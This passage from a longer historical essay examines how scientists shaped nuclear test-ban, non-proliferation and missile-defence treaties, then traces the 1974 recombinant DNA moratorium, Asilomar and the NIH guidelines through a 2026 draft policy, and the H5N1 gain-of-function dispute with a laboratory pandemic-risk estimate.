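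Khrushchev approved the publication of this work in 1958, when it suited Soviet propaganda. When Sakharov passed him a note in July 1961 arguing against new tests, Khrushchev told him in front of the other guests to leave politics to the politicians. Sakharov then helped build the 50-megaton bomb that the Soviet Union exploded that October, the largest ever tested. The next year he tried to stop a test he considered a needless duplicate, failed, and wept at his desk. He described this in his memoirs as a turning point.

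Soon afterwards his colleague Viktor Adamsky suggested reviving the idea of a ban that still allowed underground tests. Sakharov took the suggestion to the minister in charge of the weapons programme, who promised to pass it on. Sakharov was later proud of his part in the treaty. But Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and the Americans and British had proposed a draft treaty in August 1962. At most, Sakharov helped to persuade his own government to accept an existing offer.

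His regret was also selective. He blamed himself for deaths from the tests, a feeling close to agent-regret, but still believed that the Soviet Union had needed a hydrogen bomb to match the American one.

### The treaties of 1968 and 1972

Inventors' regret seems to have played little part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began pressing for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and China's first test in 1964 made the superpowers more interested in one. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs, but promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Hatz reports one view that the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in preventing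 other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

Scientists contributed more to how the Non-Proliferation Treaty works than to its adoption. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency track uranium and plutonium, which Chicago scientists had identified in 1945 as the point of control. But governments kept their own mines and reactors, which made the system far easier to accept than the Baruch Plan.

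Scientists had a much stronger influence on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which allowed each superpower only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, later cut to one. The reasoning behind it was that missile defences make both countries less safe. If one country builds a shield, its rival can no longer be sure of hitting back after an attack, so it builds more missiles to get through. The shield also works best against a small number of missiles, so its owner may be tempted to strike first and destroy most of the rival's before they can be launched.

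American scientists put this case to their Soviet counterparts at Pugwash in 1964 and in a smaller Soviet–American study group. The Soviets didn't accept it at first, and as late as June 1967 their premier, Alexei Kosygin, told the Americans that defending one's own people was plainly moral. Sakharov took the American scientists' view in his 1968 essay on peace and intellectual freedom, and his government removed him from weapons work after the essay appeared abroad. In the United States, well-known weapons scientists such as Hans Bethe attacked the government's missile defence plans. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 over funding them, and the vice-president broke the tie in favour.

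### How much credit do the scientists deserve?

*Unarmed Forces* (Evangelista, 1999) makes the fullest case that contacts among scientists changed Soviet policy. Outsiders could rarely get a hearing in Moscow, but a leader they persuaded could act without winning over a senate or a free press. A review in *Physics Today* singles out the book's detailed account of how Khrushchev came to support the test ban.

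His best example may come from the 1980s, when the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov became a close adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev announced a one-sided halt to Soviet tests starting on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the Hiroshima bombing, and kept it going through 1986. In the summer of 1986, Velikhov arranged for American seismologists to set up instruments near the main Soviet test site, a step the military had always resisted. It is hard to see how this would have happened without the scientists' network.

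Participants have made larger claims. In a 1972 draft memorandum, Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet Pugwash group, traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the 1963 test ban, the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But he was reporting to the academy that paid for the trips. Independent evidence from the Soviet side was scarce when Evangelista was writing. According to Russian Peace and Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, he told an interviewer that the archives held less than one might hope. According to a later scholars' forum published by ISSF, newer research gives a much fuller account of the Soviet participants.

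Sceptics explain the treaties by fear and self-interest. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and both leaders wanted an agreement afterwards. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, which had not yet tested a bomb and would find it harder to do so under a ban. Both sides had just finished large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground. This explanation seems mostly right for the 1963 treaty, though public alarm over fallout made atmospheric tests the natural ones to ban first. Scientists deserve credit for that alarm, since nobody can see or taste strontium-90. Their evidence probably influenced what the treaty covered more than whether there was one.

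The scientists' influence on the missile defence treaty is harder to judge. Soviet leaders adopted an argument they had rejected a few years earlier, and which their own scientists had been hearing in private. This is strong evidence of persuasion. But the leaders also had a practical motive, because their system around Moscow worked poorly and the Americans had just funded a better one. Richard Nixon used the American system as a bargaining chip, so the programme that Bethe and others tried to stop may have helped to produce the treaty they wanted. It seems about as likely as not that the two governments would have limited missile defences without the scientists.

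Regret explains little of the scientists' role in the treaties. Rotblat and Sakharov had helped build nuclear weapons and then had second thoughts, but Pauling, Commoner and Reiss had never built any. All five had evidence, access to policymakers, or both.

### A norm without an enforcer

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and this restraint, which is not in any of these treaties, is the most important since 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, but the political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued since 1999 that deterrence can't fully explain it. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991, although none of its immediate opponents could have retaliated with their own. She attributes this partly to a "nuclear taboo", meaning a widespread belief that using such weapons first is wrong, and not just a record of non-use.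 John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, complained about such a taboo in 1953 and wanted to break it down, which suggests that he found it an obstacle.

In Tannenwald's account, the taboo against using nuclear weapons grew out of popular protest, pressure from non-nuclear states and Soviet propaganda as well as the scientists' warnings, so no single group was responsible for it. A leader who broke it would face outrage and perhaps retaliation, but no inspector or court could prevent the launch.

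Critics think she overstates the taboo's strength. In Korea, American planners also worried about using up a small stockpile and about what the Soviet Union would do. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino reported in 2017 that most Americans in a survey experiment approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, if the alternative was a ground war that would kill 20,000 American soldiers. If ordinary people feel so little horror at the idea, the taboo must depend mainly on leaders and officials.

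The Pentagon is revising its guidance to put more weight on tactical nuclear weapons and limited strikes, according to *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) from the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for arms control. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said he wanted to give the president "credible, rational nuclear options". Admiral Richard Correll, who commands the strategic forces, said the aim was to make adversaries less willing to use such weapons themselves. Both statements can be sincere, but planning for limited use implies that some uses would be acceptable, which a nuclear taboo is supposed to rule out.

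### What still holds in late 2026

The 1963 treaty meets the criteria for a lasting safeguard better than any of these other agreements. An atmospheric explosion is almost impossible to hide, every later government in Washington and Moscow has kept to the ban, and the ban ended a kind of test that both militaries valued. France and China never signed and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but no country has done so since.

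The ABM Treaty held through five changes of US president. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that a large radar in Siberia violated it and agreed to dismantle the radar. George W. Bush later gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew in June 2002.

The limits on long-range nuclear weapons have also lapsed. New START, signed in 2010, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Moscow offered to keep the main limits for a time, but Washington said it wanted a better agreement that included China. DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started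 ‘Yesterday’* that talks on a replacement had still not begun by late September, and that a Kremlin spokesman said they were overdue.

Some analysts welcome the freedom. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the United States would be right to put more warheads on its existing missiles. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the administration has proposed that American and Chinese officials visit each other's nuclear sites. On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026). Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply.

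The NPT is holding up better than its review conferences. The latest ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the main obstacle as a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear facilities under international inspection. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talk of disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that those five, who agree on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft.

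Even so, no country left the treaty over the failure, and the members agreed to meet again in 2031. In 1963 Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty doesn't explain all of the difference, because American alliances and pressure also kept countries such as South Korea and Taiwan from building one. Its record with states determined to have the bomb is mixed. South Africa gave up six finished bombs before joining in 1991, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has restrained the countries without nuclear weapons much more than the five that promised to disarm.

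The halt on all nuclear tests has lasted longer than its legal standing would suggest. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 extends the earlier ban to underground tests and has 188 signatures. It is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Only North Korea has openly tested this century. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the group's director, Daryl Kimball, said in October that no state was openly violating the treaty.

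The halt to nuclear testing is under more strain than at any time since the 1990s. In late 2025, Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that another department does the testing, and it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia also threatened to test. The United States accuses Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, which both deny. It says China set off a very small explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020, but the seismic records are inconclusive.

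The old dispute over inspections has therefore returned. The treaty's worldwide network of sensors works better than its negotiators expected, but it could miss very small explosions, and inspectors can't visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force. In November about 250 experts from more than sixty countries practised such inspections in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). On 30 September the NNSA, the agency that looks after American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

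## Why did biologists pause gene splicing in 1974, and have their rules lasted?

The biologists who first joined DNA from different organisms knew the atomic scientists' story well. Robert Pollack, a young virologist, later called an experiment that Stanford researchers were planning in 1971 a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the official who issued the government's rules. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist in charge of that experiment, read Einstein's letter to Roosevelt when he looked for precedents a few years later. The physicists' regret may therefore have had some influence on what followed, although the biologists had nothing of their own to regret yet.

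### The experiment Berg gave up

Berg worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Several million people had received it by accident in contaminated polio vaccine, and by 1973 they had shown no sign of developing more cancer than other people. Berg wanted to use the virus to carry bacterial genes into animal cells to learn how genes work in mammals. Janet Mertz, a graduate student who joined his laboratory in December 1970, planned to do the reverse and put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium. The bacteria would copy the genes as they multiplied.

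Mertz described this plan in June 1971 during a summer course that Pollack was teaching at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that a strain carrying tumour-virus genes might escape and spread from person to person. He phoned Berg, who was fourteen years older and far better established, and urged him to stop. Berg thought this outrageous, and Mertz recalls in the podcast *Science, Interrupted* (Distillations, 2025) that he asked who "this kook" was.

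But Berg consulted friends, lawyers and other virologists, and he could not convince himself that the experiment was free of risk. He said he would have taken the risk if he alone had faced it, but doubted he had the right to take it for the people around him. By the end of 1971 he had stopped the work.

It is less clear how much of this was Mertz's own choice. She told the podcast that the halt distressed her and that the decision was not hers to make. But in a 1977 interview cited in Yi (2025), *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, she said she had largely come to believe that scientists shouldn't be developing genetic engineering at all. According to Yi, Mertz told Berg that she would not go on. The 1977 interview probably deserves more weight, though she may well have felt both things. Her worry was also broader than Pollack's. As a student at the Massachusetts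 Institute of Technology (MIT), she had taken a class with the biologist Ethan Signer, who warned that people might use gene manipulation for eugenics or war.

In 1972 Mertz and her colleague Ronald Davis found that a single enzyme cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which made joining two pieces far easier. She used it to make DNA that could, in theory, have copied SV40 genes inside *E. coli*. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried, she said she had destroyed the material in a steam steriliser. Because of Berg's caution, researchers working with less worrying genes beat his laboratory to one of the biggest discoveries in biology. Two of them, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), eventually held the patents.

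In November 1969, the Harvard scientists Jonathan Beckwith and James Shapiro isolated a single bacterial gene, then called a press conference to say that "the bad far outweighs the good" in their work. Shapiro announced that he was leaving science. This was closer to regret than anything Berg expressed, but it led to no rule. Pollack had objected to one experiment for a reason that Berg could check, whereas Beckwith and Shapiro were worried about what governments might one day do with genetics, which gave other laboratories no specific work to stop.

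### The letter of July 1974

Berg and Pollack arranged a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. Many biologists still moved cultures by sucking them into a glass tube, with only a cotton plug to protect their mouths. When Berg had his staff's blood tested, every sample showed exposure to the tumour virus SV40, although nobody was ill. At the meeting he compared carelessness to Russian roulette. Francis Black of Yale replied, in effect, that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths.

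Then the technique became easy. By March 1973 Cohen and Boyer had spliced together plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange, and grown the result in *E. coli*. Boyer described the work in June at a research conference in New Hampshire, where two younger scientists asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the dangers. Participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy asked Berg to do it.

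By this time, scientists were phoning Berg to ask for materials. Some were planning what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and when he asked whether they had thought about the risks, he found they hadn't. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some wanted to do the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

Berg met six colleagues at MIT on 17 April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. They did so that July in an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), with eleven signatures, including those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

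- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have;
- joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

The signers also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. They called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern was anticipatory, based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

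Every laboratory seems to have complied. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* both describe the moratorium as universal. Several things made it easy to follow. It covered only two types of work and was meant to last a few months. The signers included many of the field's leaders, and newcomers often needed materials from them. And because everyone stopped at once, no laboratory fell behind its rivals.

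### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 people came to the second Asilomar meeting, which ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg settled the invitation list, which had about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries. A few lawyers came too, and sixteen journalists could attend if they filed no stories until the meeting ended. The organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda.

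The scientists soon got stuck because they had to rank experiments by danger with hardly any data, and each had an interest in how the others ranked his own work. One participant remarked that they were trying to write new commandments with no Moses in sight. Watson complained that they couldn't even measure the risks, and wanted to lift the moratorium whether or not there were guidelines.

On the last evening, the lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable if someone was hurt. Berg said later that this "put the fear of God into the audience". Alexander Capron, a law professor, told them that they were not competent to weigh the risks of their work against its benefits, because "that is a social decision". The scientists acted on the warning about liability much more readily than on Capron's point. The organisers stayed up writing a statement, and nearly everyone accepted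 it the next morning. Grace reports that Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against it.

The organisers' final version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), concluded that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated risk. It set out four levels of containment.

| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
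|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Experiments with hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be very small | Laboratory coats, plugged pipettes, no eating or smoking |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host organism more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Work that could well produce a significantly harmful organism | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened host bacteria |
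| High | Work that could seriously endanger staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened hosts |

The most original idea was to breed weakened host bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. Biologists would hold off on a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs or with genes for toxins. Berg and his colleagues also wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in, much as Collingridge would soon advise for new technologies in general.

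### How a promise became a condition of funding

NIH had already set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that Berg's group had asked for. The committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules right after the meeting, then spent most of 1975 arguing over three drafts of longer-term rules. When it reached agreement in December, Donald Fredrickson, the new director of NIH, told the chairman he wanted a public hearing first. Many scientists resented this, since NIH had no legal duty to consult anyone about conditions for its own grants.

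Fredrickson released the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar statement, as NIH (1976) noted when announcing them. They combined four levels of physical containment with three of biological containment. At the middle biological level, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

These were guidelines, not regulations, so breaking them was not an offence. But they applied to NIH's own laboratories and its roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors. NIH paid for the great majority of this research and could withdraw its money, so grants were the point of control. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency funding most of the work should not also police it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

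NIH probably stepped in just in time. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalled that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists". The biologists' concern had led to a pause of some months and determined what the rules said, but NIH, as a funder, was needed to keep the rules in force after that.

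Because the guidelines were enforced through public funding, they did not bind anyone who didn't need it. Other federal agencies agreed to apply the guidelines to their own research in the autumn of 1976, but companies could ignore them. Boyer co-founded a company, Genentech, that year. In May 1977 a committee of the agencies concluded that only an act of Congress could extend the rules to everyone.

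Some scientists covered by the rules broke them. Yi mentions that during the race to clone the insulin gene, researchers at UCSF used a plasmid before NIH had certified it. The clearest punishment came in 1981, when NIH took grant money away from Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without permission.

### Cambridge and Congress

The day NIH released its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held an evening hearing on whether to allow the research at all. Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory, and the mayor, Al Vellucci, an old opponent of the university, talked to the press about incurable diseases and Frankenstein. Singer came to explain the science but left most of the officials confused. The session lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month halt and appointed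 a review board of residents, among them a nun, an engineer and a community activist.

The board visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates: David Baltimore, who had helped run Asilomar, and George Wald, who opposed the research. It then recommended that the city adopt the NIH guidelines as law, and the council did so, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. The board's members were laypeople, and after studying the question they ended up close to the scientists' own position. The ordinance was stronger than the guidelines in one way, because it applied no matter who paid for the research.

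Elsewhere the biologists resisted legislation. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, but the governor vetoed it after furious lobbying by Zinder and others. In Congress, one proposal included prison terms and fines of up to $50,000. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission of eleven members, most of them non-scientists, to license laboratories. By Distillations' count, members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills by 1978. Fredrickson counted twelve in the 1977–78 Congress.

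None of the bills passed. Scientists and their societies lobbied hard against them, Congress was divided, and the feared accidents did not happen. Kennedy eventually dropped his own bill. The government asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to apply the guidelines to private companies, which partly solved the problem.

Environmental groups also went to court. In one of two suits filed in May 1977, the plaintiff tried to block an experiment that NIH had designed to measure the risk. The judge let the experiment go ahead.

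### Sorry to have raised the alarm

Watson eventually came to regret the warning itself. He had backed an international meeting partly to keep the pause short, and by the time it opened he thought he was a "jackass" for signing the letter. In 1977 he called the moratorium "a silly emotional response which we as scientists should all be ashamed of". He compared it to the rush in the early 1960s to build fallout shelters for a nuclear war that never came.

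Berg was more guarded. In March 1977 the television journalist Jim Lehrer asked him whether he had regrets. Berg said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. He was spending his days at hearings and council meetings and had little time for research. He described the whole exercise to a senator as "nightmarish and disastrous".

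In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of the 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm and that experience had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the risks. He never published it, because the threat of legislation had faded. That record was weaker evidence than it looks, since the scientists had been working under precautions. Better evidence came from infection specialists, who thought it very unlikely that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Fredrickson admitted that the biologists should have brought in such specialists before writing the rules. The biologists could therefore have avoided some of their overestimate of the risk, but that doesn't make the pause a mistake. In 1974 the signers did not know how large the risk was, and they lost only a few months by waiting. Fredrickson, who had to deal with the political consequences,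 still thought that scientists facing similar uncertainty should do the same.

Watson and Berg had both come to think that the warning was a greater danger to research than the research was to people. Berg used his standing as the man who had raised the alarm to argue against new laws. He later softened, saying before his death in 2023 that the organisers had "bungled things" but had "built some sort of edifice", and he was proud of it.

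### Were the scientists protecting the public or themselves?

Critics think the conference kept control in scientists' hands by narrowing the debate. People were worried about whether anyone should redesign living things, who would profit and what armies would do with the results. At Asilomar the question became how to stop bacteria getting out of a laboratory, on which biologists were the obvious authorities. The historian Susan Wright made this argument at length in *Molecular Politics* (1994). Yi lists J. Benjamin Hurlbut among several scholars who find the meeting too technocratic and fault it for excluding wider ethical and social concerns.

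Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, summarises a harsher version, in which calls for public participation frightened the biologists into organising the conference, where self-interest mattered more than altruism. The dates don't support this as an account of how the concern began. Pollack rang Berg in 1971, and Berg stopped his experiment that year, even though the public had heard nothing about it and his group lost by stopping. The charge fits the 1975 conference better, because by then the organisers did want to show that scientists could govern themselves, and fear of lawsuits broke the deadlock.

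Money was also a factor by 1975. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Berg knew about it. The university argued that a patent would help it control how safely people used the method. Yi finds little evidence that the patent did so.

Defenders reply that laboratory safety was the urgent question, and that the people at the meeting could do something about it in four days. Baltimore has said that things would have been "a lot worse" without the pause and the meeting. The public also gained a say afterwards, although the scientists had not planned it. Under government pressure, NIH added more lay members to the RAC at the end of 1978, and a former congressman became its chairman. Fredrickson had feared that laypeople would not follow the science, but later decided they had helped calm the dispute.

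The critics seem right that the agenda was too narrow. Mertz believed that society, not scientists, should decide which discoveries it wanted, and that view had no obvious place in a discussion of pipettes and air locks. But a conference that also took on eugenics and germ warfare might well have agreed on nothing, and the safety rules would then have come later or from Congress.

### From the revision of 1979 to the draft of 2026

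NIH soon began to loosen the guidelines. A revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and gave more responsibility to universities' own biosafety committees. A year later, NIH moved nearly all the remaining experiments to the lowest containment level. Distillations writes that the guidelines stopped being mandatory in 1981, but NIH still describes them as a condition of its grants.

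The RAC, the committee that Berg's group had asked for in 1974, lasted longer than most of the restrictions. As fears about *E. coli* faded, it took up human gene therapy and reviewed proposed trials in public. In August 2018 NIH (2018) proposed to end those reviews and remove the committee from the guidelines. It did both in April 2019, after the RAC had existed for almost forty-five years, and turned the committee into a panel that advises on new technologies in general.

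The guidelines continued to change. In April 2024, NIH (2024) added requirements for laboratory work on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population. Since June 2025, biosafety committees have had to publish their minutes, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

The guidelines do well on two criteria for a lasting safeguard, enforcement and survival, and have stayed in force under every president since Gerald Ford. There is less evidence that they have stopped a powerful party from doing what it wanted. They delayed a good deal of research between 1976 and 1979, but this mostly affected the profession that had proposed them, and NIH relaxed the rules when its members changed their minds. Even so, biologists gained safer habits that would have been worth having anyway. Grace notes that Berg considered this one of Asilomar's most important results.

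NIH now plans to replace the guidelines. It published a draft policy in *Request for Comment* (NIH, 2026) on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the current guidelines will apply until at least spring 2027.

The draft covers more than the guidelines do, but some of its procedures are looser. The guidelines apply to work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new policy would also cover toxins, unmodified germs that cause disease in people, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause mad cow disease. According to NIH's comparison (2026), universities would have to post all their accident reports on a public website. Outsiders now have to request these reports under freedom of information law. Universities would also need NIH's approval for a written promise to comply, renewed every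 four years. A separate federal policy, which NIH announced in July in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), covers experiments that could make dangerous pathogens worse.

The draft mostly loosens the rules for lower-risk work. One member of a biosafety committee could approve some kinds of work that now need the full committee. Universities could lower the containment for moderately dangerous organisms without asking NIH, but NIH would keep the first decision on the most dangerous ones. The rules would no longer cover genetically modified plants. Some of these changes don't reduce current oversight, since one member's approval of research on an ordinary, unmodified germ is still more than the guidelines require today. On balance, the draft seems to extend oversight more than it weakens it, although much will depend on how carefully universities use their new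 discretion.

Under the draft, an institution that takes any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all its relevant research, whoever pays for it. A company that takes none could still ignore the policy, the same gap that worried Congress in 1977. NIH has asked for suggestions on how to encourage laboratories without NIH funding to comply voluntarily.

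## What happened when virologists stood by their risky experiments?

The biologists of 1974 put off experiments that nobody had yet done, but the virologist Ron Fouchier had already finished his when he described it at a conference in Malta in September 2011. His team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu until it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had done something similar with a hybrid of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus.

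Scientists call this gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, and the dispute concerns the small part that makes pathogens more dangerous. By 2011 H5N1 was known to have infected fewer than 600 people and had killed about 60 per cent of them, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. The two groups had partly removed this barrier to its spread.

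### The case for making a dangerous virus

Fouchier told the journal *Science* that his virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He later toned this down, saying ferrets that caught it through the air had not died, but he never apologised for making it.

He and Kawaoka argued that H5N1 was already mutating uncontained in poultry flocks across Asia and Africa. Some flu experts doubted that it could ever spread between mammals, and if they were wrong, governments needed to know. With a list of the genetic changes that would allow such spread, people monitoring birds would know what to look for, and laboratories could test vaccines and drugs in advance. Kawaoka wrote in *Nature* in January 2012 that it would be irresponsible not to study how the virus might become transmissible. NIH had paid for both projects. Its director, Francis Collins, and Anthony Fauci, who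 ran its infectious disease institute, defended them in the *Washington Post* as a risk worth taking.

The best argument for the experiments is that they showed the danger was real. The watch list is a weaker argument, because it helps only if someone collects and sequences viruses from poultry quickly enough to act, and because a mutation that matters in one strain may do little in another. Still, American health officials have used the findings when deciding which strains to prepare vaccines against.

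### Sixty days that lasted a year

At first, officials worried mainly about terrorists. In December 2011 a US government advisory board, set up after the anthrax letters of 2001, asked both groups to publish their results without the methods. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. In their letter they defended the experiments and presented the pause as time to explain the benefits.

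The board relented in March after seeing revised manuscripts, though it voted only 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his paper to an American journal, and he did so under protest. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The researchers' pause lasted until January 2013. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes two sets of rules that the US government released the next month, on 21 February. One required officials to weigh the risks and benefits of certain H5N1 experiments before funding them.

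The flu researchers gave up a year of work in a pause that resembled the 1974 moratorium, but Fouchier and Kawaoka already had their main results when they stopped. They were also trying to calm other people's fears, which they thought exaggerated, whereas Paul Berg had shared the fears behind the earlier pause.

### The accidents of 2014

In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had failed to kill the bacteria before passing them on. A few weeks later, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Then the CDC admitted that one of its laboratories had contaminated a sample of a mild flu virus with H5N1 and sent it to another laboratory, where chickens infected with it died.

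Nobody fell ill, and none of these accidents involved gain-of-function research. But the defence of that research depended on the best laboratories being competent, and the CDC's were supposed to be among the best.

On 14 July a group of scientists and policy experts, the Cambridge Working Group, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They called for a halt to the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits, and suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process. Several hundred people eventually signed their statement. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that researchers could do the work safely under existing rules. Its supporters included Fouchier and Kawaoka.

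Many of the critics were epidemiologists, bacteriologists and public health specialists. They knew enough to judge the work and had much less to lose from a pause than the people doing it. That doesn't make them right, but it means the pressure came from neighbouring fields rather than from virologists who regretted their work.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous. It cited the recent accidents and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. Unlike the 2012 pause, this one stopped researchers who wanted to continue. NIH halted 21 projects and later let 10 resume.

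### How likely is a pandemic from a laboratory?

In December 2014, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a leader of the Cambridge group, published an estimate of the danger in the journal *mBio* with Thomas Inglesby of Johns Hopkins University. They calculated it by multiplying three quantities.

- **An infection in the laboratory.** American records for high-containment laboratories showed four infections in roughly 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year.
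- **Spread outside it.** Models of how outbreaks begin gave a 5 to 60 per cent chance that one infected worker would start a wide epidemic of a contagious flu.
- **Deaths.** A new pandemic flu might infect between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of humanity, and kill anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent of those infected.

Together, the first two give a chance of between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent that one laboratory will start a pandemic in one year. For ten laboratories working for ten years, the risk would be roughly 1 to 10 per cent. Including the number of people a pandemic would kill gives an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. In nearly every year nobody would die, but the average is high because a rare pandemic would kill so many people. The range of deaths is wide mainly because nobody knows how deadly the virus would be in people.

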